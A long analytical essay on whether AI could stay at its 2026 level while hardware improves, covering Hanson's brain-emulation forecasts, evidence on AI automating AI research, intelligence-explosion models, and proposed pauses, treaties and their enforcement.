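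Brain emulations, or "ems", would change the economy quickly, as Alexander explains in *Book Review* (2016). An employer who needs a thousand programmers could find one excellent em and copy her a thousand times. Wages would fall to about the cost of renting the hardware, and within a few years there could be trillions of ems. Hanson expected this analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10% regardless.

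### Five to ten per cent in twenty years

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he attended a conference in his old field, the use of probability in AI. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in words. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and thought only 7.9% described an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human ability, without speeding up.

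He then put the same question to other researchers with about twenty years' experience, and had asked around fifteen by 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists answers of 5% from Melanie Mitchell for reasoning by analogy, 20% from Claire Cardie for language, and less than 1% from Aaron Dollar for robotic grasping. In constraint satisfaction, the field that includes SAT solving, programs had passed human level before the twenty years began.

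If a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years. At 10%, it takes 200 years. This calculation gives the book's forecast that half of AI's subfields will need two to four centuries to reach human level. Hanson calls the method an outside view because it relies on what researchers have already seen in their own fields instead of their guesses about the future.

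Hanson chose the researchers haphazardly. Open Philanthropy described them as people he "happened to ask". Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that such a small sample might include too many slow fields or too many people who are hard to impress. Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years.

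### The same sum with a larger survey

A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers asked a version of Hanson's question, about progress since each person entered the field instead of over a fixed twenty years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied his method to both surveys. Mitchell's answer of 5% in twenty years, for example, gives 400 years in total. Subtracting those twenty years and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372, which is also the median for Hanson's survey.

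| Researchers | Answers | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts do the same. Doing so raised the figure from 36 years to 142, so experience explains part of the difference, though only eight people qualified. The choice of fields may explain some of the rest, since the 2016 survey left out areas such as knowledge representation, where the researchers Hanson asked had seen little progress.

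If progress in a field has sped up, veterans and newcomers can give very different estimates of how long the rest will take. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. A veteran of the full twenty years has seen 15% and would extrapolate to another 113 years. A newcomer who saw only the last five years has seen 10 of the remaining 95 points and would extrapolate to about 43 more years. The newcomer's estimate is better if the faster pace lasts. In the 2016 survey, 67% of the researchers said progress was accelerating, compared with four of the nine who answered that question for Hanson.

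### What the sum implies about hardware

The computing power available for AI grew perhaps a thousandfold in the twenty years Hanson's researchers were describing. A trillionfold gain would take four such periods. At the 5–10% per period that Hanson extrapolates, AI would move only another 20–40% of the way to human level. If this calculation is right, a scenario that combines far-future hardware with AI well below human level is coherent.

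Covering the whole distance at that rate would take far more computing than evolution used to produce people. A thousandfold gain every twenty years multiplies to about 10⁵⁶ over 372 years, while Cotra's estimate for all the brains in evolutionary history is less than 10¹⁸ times the compute used to train GPT-3. So either the later percentage points come much faster than the early ones, or compute has little to do with progress.

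The first possibility is common with exponential growth. A computer that doubles in speed every two years for forty years reaches a tenth of its final speed after about 33 years. An observer extrapolating in a straight line at that point would expect the rest to take another 300 years, but it takes only seven. Hanson's forecast would hold under the second possibility, but he has weakened the case for that possibility by suggesting that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms and lack the hardware to explore most of them.

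### Crop yields and neuroscientists

A richer world could also spend more on AI research. Hanson answers in the book that extra funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cites for this and found that it compares crop productivity with government spending on agricultural research. It doesn't cover other fields or private funding, which Alexander says often has a much larger effect.

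Hanson has also argued that where people have measured it, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. But even under this rule, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, turning four centuries into forty years.

Alexander's more serious complaint is that Hanson held AI to a stricter standard than brain emulation. Hanson asked AI researchers about their past progress and extrapolated from it, but as far as Alexander could tell, he didn't ask any neuroscientists when emulation might be possible and relied instead on a few optimistic futurists. Applied to emulation, the same method might also have predicted a very long wait. The simplest nervous system anyone had tried to emulate belonged to a nematode worm with 302 neurons, and the leading project, OpenWorm, was reluctant to claim that its worm behaved like a real one. Alexander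 added that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. For example, they built cars without first understanding muscles, and the first aeroplane without flapping wings.

In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says he is an expert on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, but claims less expertise on how likely that is. He spends the rest of the reply on whether em lives would be worth living and doesn't answer the objections to his survey. Focusing on consequences rather than likelihood is reasonable for a book about an em society, but it leaves the forecast of weak AI with little support.

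### What an em society could do with its computers

Alexander also compares the book with *Star Wars*, in which people fly starfighters by hand even though they have the technology to cross a galaxy. Stories need human characters, and he suspects that Hanson's future centers on ems for a similar reason. Whether an em society would lack capable AI depends on what else its computers could do.

Suppose there are a trillion ems and each needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for a brain. Their computers could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about a hundredth of a second. Cotra's median estimate for training a brain-like network on medium-length tasks is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which 1% of this hardware could perform in about a year. If each em needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same share of the hardware would take about 95 years. The scenario is therefore more consistent if running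 a brain takes less computing power, because a given number of ems then needs less hardware, and there is less to use for training anything else.

Ems could also do the research themselves. According to one objection that Hanson has answered, a million of the best AI researchers, each a hundred times as productive as the average and running a million times faster than a person, would do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. The calculation assumes only about a thousand average researchers until now, so the ems would work a hundred billion times as fast as those researchers.

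Hanson replied that an em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so a million of them would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at ordinary speed. The em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also expected most innovation to come from outside formal research, and inventions in different fields to depend on one another. Studying ems' brain circuits might help AI researchers, but he compared the task to learning programming from someone else's tangled code and doubted that it would even double their speed.

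The point about cost is the strongest of these. Diminishing returns alone would not delay AI for long, because even under the square-root rule, a hundred billion times the effort would cut three centuries to about eight hours. But the cost would delay AI only until the economy was large enough to pay it, and Hanson expects the em economy to grow very fast.

### A year or two that lasts for centuries

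Hanson accepts that the age of em would be short in calendar time, and measures its length in doublings of the economy. If human-level AI is three centuries away at the present rate of one doubling every fifteen years, it is twenty doublings away. If ems arrived halfway there, ten doublings would remain. Factories today can produce machines worth as much as their own in one to three months, but a shortage of workers keeps the economy from growing that fast. Ems would remove that shortage. If the economy then doubled every month, ordinary AI would reach human level in ten months.

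Some of the growth would come from making more ems rather than from inventing things, which could raise the number of doublings from ten to twenty. Hanson's *Caplan on Age of Em* puts the length of the era at a year or two.

The ems would experience this period as much longer. Hanson expects them to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling. If doublings are monthly, that is about 1,200 times human speed, and ten doublings would last at least a thousand years for the ems. Generations of them could work, retire and see their customs change while AI remained weaker than they were.

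This is a good answer to the complaint that the era would be too short to be worth studying. But the book is a poor precedent for scenarios in which fast computers and weak AI coexist for centuries of ordinary time, because the age of em might be far shorter than that. The computers in Hanson's scenario also run capable software, since an em is itself a program with human abilities.

Slower growth would make the era last longer in calendar years. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, objected that planning rules, regulations and resource shortages would stop an economy from doubling every month. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming and industry, and that societies eventually overcame those obstacles. If Caplan is right and ems barely speed up growth, ten doublings would take 150 years, and weak AI could coexist with ems for several human generations.

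### Flies and language models

Ten years after the book appeared, the most advanced brain emulation is a partial one of a fruit fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, as The Decoder reports in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head and feeds.

Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains how much of such a brain model comes from measurement. A map of a fly's brain, finished in 2024, shows how 139,255 neurons connect through about 50 million synapses. It doesn't show how strong each signal is or how synapses change when the fly learns. The modellers therefore estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and gave every neuron the same firing threshold. When they stimulated the model's sugar-detecting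 neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

A newer map covers 166,700 neurons and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It took ten years to make, and people spent 44 person-years checking the computer's tracing by hand. Two days after the map was published in September, a graduate student had the virtual fly moving around the game Minecraft with the help of GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Mineault warns in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the whole loop from the senses to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

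Eon hopes to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, though a mouse has over 500 times as many neurons as a fly, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that mapping a mouse's brain alone would take about five years and $100 million, down from a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and at least $7 billion for human proofreading. The essay predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within a few decades, so Hanson's "roughly a century" for ems may be too cautious.

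His forecast for ordinary AI has done much worse. A field that had covered 5% of the distance by 2012 and kept the same pace would have reached 8.5% by 2026. That figure is hard to believe for language or mathematics, given what the models of 2026 can do. AI is also helping emulation to catch up. A Google program that traces neurons and proofreads the result is one of the advances behind the cheaper mouse map, and the Minecraft fly took only two days partly because a language model helped with the programming.

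### What Hanson says now

Hanson kept the forecast after language models arrived. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, he put the median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years. He still thought ems were slightly more likely than language models to reach that level first. He wrote that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that one of them had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI in 1983.

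Hanson preferred to track how much the world pays for AI compared with human workers, a share he said was very low and rising very slowly. It is still low, with Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 at about 0.03% of world output. But that revenue had more than tripled in three months, so the slow rise that reassured Hanson has ended for at least one company.

In 2026 Hanson was still giving talks about the book, including one titled *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute meeting. His *AI is Acceleration* (2026) argues that recent events have taught us little more about AI's effects on society, and discusses AIs and ems together as future workers who will push wages down to subsistence level. It does not repeat the 2150 date or predict whether AIs or ems will come first.

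Other forecasters now expect capable AI much sooner. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. Even if that is decades too early, capable AI would probably still arrive before anyone could emulate a person, since a human brain has at least two million times as many synapses as the fly's. AI would then already be doing the jobs that Hanson expected the first ems to take. Hanson could still be right about the order if AI stopped improving for several decades while brain mapping continued.

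## Whether AI at the 2026 level would stay there

How long AI could go without improving depends partly on how good it already is. LeCun's digit reader of 1989 could run forever on a far-future computer without getting better at reading digits, because it can only sort images into ten classes. A person with a better idea would have to improve it. AI that does research could use the same computer to look for better training methods, and its owners could use what it found to train a better model.

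This makes the three readings harder to separate. A 2026 model copied unchanged to a far-future computer is a frozen program. But if its owners ask it to do AI research and it succeeds, methods are no longer frozen, and capability probably won't stay frozen for long. A writer who puts the AI of 2026 on such a computer therefore has to explain why nobody asks it to do this research, or why it fails.

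By October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from half a day in May. On a far-future computer with a trillion times the computing power, one researcher could run nearly six trillion agent-days in a day. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, guess that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software. One researcher would then have at least five million times as many working hours available as the whole field, though those hours would be of little use if the agents couldn't do the work.

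### What AI contributes to AI research

AI agents can do a fair amount of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) sorts the research tasks that its staff gave to agents by how long a person would have needed. Between March and October, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of this rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

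People still supplied nearly all the main ideas. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (Infobae, 2026) describes interviews with the researchers behind two recent models. The pretraining researchers said people came up with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

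Models also seem to judge research proposals worse than people do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing at random would give 50%, and the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77%. However, the test measures only agreement with experts, and a model that disagrees with them might be right.

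Good judgement about which experiments to run matters less on a far-future computer, because a developer with compute to spare could run the unpromising ones too. *Tastybench toward measuring research taste in LLM* describes this judgement as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same machine.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, provides the best evidence that the AI of 2026 might waste a far-future computer. Its researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious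 aims within a day and never changed course afterwards. Both runs left more than half of the budget for model use unspent, although the agents were told to use it.

A bigger budget would hardly have fixed those papers. But these are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The tasks were also hard to score automatically. Much of the work of improving a language model is easier to score, because a developer can train a small model with the proposed change and measure whether its loss falls.

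### Whether progress has sped up

If AI already does useful research, it should perhaps be improving faster than before. The most detailed study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI.

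METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

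The estimate is fragile, however. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

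OpenAI's output rose much less than its use of agents. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's general trend since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, in a period when the agents' working time grew elevenfold. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

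OpenAI's data on pretraining show a much sharper change. The company measured the loss of 13 models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics has a loss of about 0.76. A drop of that size would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later one.

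AI probably didn't cause most of this acceleration. OpenAI credits it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. This would explain both the slow period and the fast one, and it fits Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved greatly over those years through later stages of training, which pretraining loss leaves out, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

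An earlier acceleration in AI capabilities also had a cause other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. One of its four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

There is therefore good evidence that AI contributes to AI research, but only weak evidence of how much it speeds up that research overall. Even without a speed-up, AI could keep improving. Anthropic's models were already improving before October 2025, and the scenario requires that improvement to stop altogether.

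### When improvement feeds on itself

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the hardware stayed the same. Better software would let the same computer run more AI researchers, which would speed up the search for further improvements. But those improvements would also get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Their small example starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the computer can run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers than the last, and the table compares a case where it takes three times as many with one where it takes one and a half times as many.

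| Researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

If each doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, progress slows, because the number of researchers only doubles. If each needs one and a half times as much, it takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 2 months, the total never exceeds 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, however many doublings follow. In reality progress would slow as the software approached some limit, but it might go a long way first. Eth and Davidson call this accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion.

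They summarise the balance in a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. At r = 1 the doublings take equal time. With r = 0.7 each takes 35% longer than the last, and with r = 3 each takes only 63% as long.

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of people working on a problem over the same period. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, and what the formula implies if the programs did their own research.

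| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 77% |
| SAT solving | 3.5 | 61% |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and counting researchers is a crude way to measure effort. Eth and Davidson raise their guess for AI to between 1 and 4 because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after training.

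AI that still depends on people would not follow this model exactly. An agent that finishes half of its tasks can speed up its human colleagues' work, but it still needs them to do the rest. The model describes where the AI of 2026 might lead if people kept improving it until it could do all of the work itself.

### Experiments need compute

These estimates of r may look so high because computers were getting faster throughout the period behind them. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some methods only become useful on larger machines. With the hardware fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computer time. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves it unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down.

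Researchers can get more out of a fixed supply of compute. More efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear.

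This objection does not apply on a far-future computer. With 10³⁹ FLOP, agents could train a model the size of GPT-3 about three million billion times. If only one proposed change in a billion improved the training method, they could test proposals at random and still find about three million good ones. Some bad proposals would pass by luck, but the agents could retest the promising ones on fresh text.

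This is the same repeated guessing that makes weak models useful when there is a reliable checker, except that the good guesses are now used to build a better model. It would suit the agents of 2026, which are much better at running experiments than at choosing which ones to run.

Getting past the AI of 2026 doesn't require training the largest possible model. Developers could test their ideas at the full scale of GPT-6 Astra about a trillion times. Compute would still be scarce for someone who wanted to train the largest possible model, because one run could take the whole budget.

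### Some steps take a fixed time

A faster computer helps less with steps that must happen one after another. Training adjusts a model many times, and each adjustment depends on the one before. Leading developers spend months on a training run. If every new generation of AI took months to train, AI systems doing research could not improve themselves every few days, however clever they were.

Eth and Davidson think training runs could become shorter. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model. Extra hardware can also shorten runs, up to a point, by processing more examples at once.

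Other delays come from outside the computer, because people have to decide what a model is for and whether it is safe to use. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened its testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The article also mentions that hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of researchers' time and slow the rest of the work.

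That share limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI made half of the work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would go only twice as fast. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, even with a trillion agents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model put themselves at about 12 times their normal productivity on average, while METR found the models improving only about twice as fast. The work that AI hasn't sped up may explain this gap, but the staff may also have overestimated their gains.

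Fixed delays limit how fast AI improves, but they can't keep it at one level for centuries. If each generation took a full year and was only 10% more efficient than the last, AI would be nearly 14,000 times as efficient after a hundred years. Training time can explain why AI hasn't changed yet in a story set a few weeks after the far-future computer arrives, but not in one set in the year 3000.

### Ideas get harder to find

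The objection that could hold for centuries is that new ideas get harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the belief that AI will improve explosively, argues that researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. If more work eventually brought almost no improvement, more researchers and faster computers would hardly help.

Computer chips are the usual example of this problem, since their millionfold improvement took an 18-fold rise in effort. But that is about 20 doublings of performance for only about four of effort, or nearly five per doubling of effort. If chips had designed their successors with no other help, progress would have sped up. Harder ideas stop an acceleration only if r falls below 1, and even then AI keeps improving for a while. In a case Eth and Davidson work out, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes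 a month, the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in slightly less than a year.

Even if ideas got harder to find quickly, that would not stop someone with a far-future computer from taking AI well past its starting level. In the earlier case, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. Suppose the work starts with a trillion AI researchers, who get in each other's way so badly that output grows only with the square root of their number. They would still complete about 20 doublings in the first year, a millionfold gain in efficiency, while a single researcher under the same rule would complete two. This calculation ignores the time that thinking and training take, so no real project would move this fast.

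AI would stay at the 2026 level only if there were a ceiling just above the models of 2026. As software approaches the best that any method can achieve, r falls towards zero and extra effort stops producing improvements. But there is little reason to expect the ceiling to be so low. Eth and Davidson point out that people are probably not the most intelligent creatures possible, just the first on Earth able to do science. Training GPT-6 Astra also took about a thousand times as much computation as Cotra estimates a human brain uses while growing up, so it is possible to learn with far less.

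The developers had not reached a ceiling by late 2026 either. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's speed-up came from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. OpenAI had an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra and expected further new abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, though it could not say what they would be. The ceiling may be closer in subjects where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as predicting the effects of a law, than in mathematics or programming. AI could then level off in those subjects while still improving at programming, and therefore probably at AI research.

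## Rules and other ways capability could be held down

If no technical limit keeps AI at its 2026 level, people would have to keep it there. The argument's second premise is that some owners of better hardware will use it to build better AI. One determined developer is enough to make that true, so a defender of the scenario needs something that stops every developer for the whole period the scenario covers.

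A company or country that pauses AI development alone achieves little. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), industry leaders increasingly agree that AI may soon need to slow down, but no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

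### What people are proposing

Most current proposals would slow AI down rather than stop it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause.

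In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law for leading developers but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan includes risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block unsafe models. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

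Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short and wants developers to stop instead. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 90 days to about a year and a half. Delays of this length matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe, but they would make no noticeable difference to a scenario set in the year 3000.

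Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, even perfect inspections would not persuade him to support one.

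A bill in the US Congress comes closer to the scenario. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI while a new federal agency writes its rules. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The best models of 2026 are already close to that, so the ban could hold American AI at roughly its present level while chips kept improving. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill's sponsors also want international agreements, without which developers abroad could keep advancing AI.

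### A treaty on chips and research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such an agreement in detail. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra used, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s working at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use for evading the ban.

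Existing AI could stay in service as long as it was safe, so the result would be close to the frozen-program reading.

A limit on computing would not be enough to hold AI capability down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that AI would keep improving even if computing were capped below the amount developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms would still get better. Scher and colleagues estimate the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third the size of the previous year's to rule out the same level of AI. A single invention can also bring several years' worth of progress at once, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing.

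The treaty would therefore also ban some research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that the smaller training runs the treaty still allowed used only approved methods.

This part of the plan gets harder as AI improves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions that such experts are rare and that their work is likely to be automated. Once an AI model can do the research, anyone with a copy and a fast computer can use it as a research team. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before that point, because afterwards they would need more invasive measures to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

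By late 2026, AI was already doing some of this research. A treaty signed in 2010 would have been much easier to enforce, because it could have allowed chess engines on computers of any speed.

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades if necessary, but would end once researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems and governments could prevent misuse. Most other proposals are also temporary, since a permanent halt would give up the benefits of better AI. For the scenario to come true, far-future hardware would have to arrive before the conditions for ending a halt were met, or governments would have to keep the halt after its original purpose no longer applied.

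### The falling price of a banned training run

Better hardware makes any ban harder to enforce because it makes breaking the ban cheaper. If computing gets ten times cheaper every eight years, which is about the rate at which AI chips have improved since the early 2010s, a banned training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in 24 years.

| Years from now | Cost of the same run | Who could probably afford it |
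|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | A few companies and governments |
| 8 | $100 million | Many large companies |
| 24 | $1 million | Small firms and university departments |
| 40 | $10,000 | Many private individuals |

At first, inspectors can focus on a few enormous data centres. After 24 years they have to watch every organisation that can spend a million dollars, and after 40 years they have to watch people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

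Their own limit would run into this problem sooner. At the same rate, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $1,000 in 22 years. Governments would then have to inspect ordinary home computers or raise the limit.

If research also continued, and made methods three times more efficient each year, the billion-dollar run would cost only about $15,000 after eight years. A research ban would therefore gain a lot of time, but even a perfect one would not stop the price from falling as hardware improved.

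After 96 years, computing is a trillion times cheaper and the run costs a tenth of a cent. The ban would then have to stop everyone from spending that little, and ten dollars would pay for a run ten thousand times as large. Suppose ten million people have a suitable computer and one in a million of them tries the run each year. If the police stop 99% of these attempts, one will still succeed about every ten years.

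These prices cover only computing. Someone breaking the rules would also need training data, working software and the knowledge to use them. But data and software are easy to copy once somebody leaks them, and a model from 2026 could help with the knowledge.

Enforcement could get easier too. A government with far-future computers could run trillions of copies of a 2026 model to monitor every other computer. Such a system might catch nearly everyone who broke the rules, but the government would have to trust the people running it not to train a better model themselves.

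### How long rivals would keep to an agreement

Governments might abandon a treaty long before training became cheap enough for individuals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have agreed to pause but could secretly continue. Each needs enough time to discover cheating and respond before the other gains a decisive lead.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because four fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During the pause, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project would pose a greater threat as time passes, even if everybody had obeyed the rules until then. Two years into the pause, the follower could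 catch up in less than six months.

The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring. After 18.9 months in this example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, but if the cost were doubled, the two countries would never have had enough reason to sign.

Gan's figures are illustrative and aren't a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The result also depends heavily on how fast hardware improves. In Gan's example, computing power grows about ninefold in those 18.9 months. At 49% a year, the recent growth rate of performance per dollar, that would take about five and a half years.

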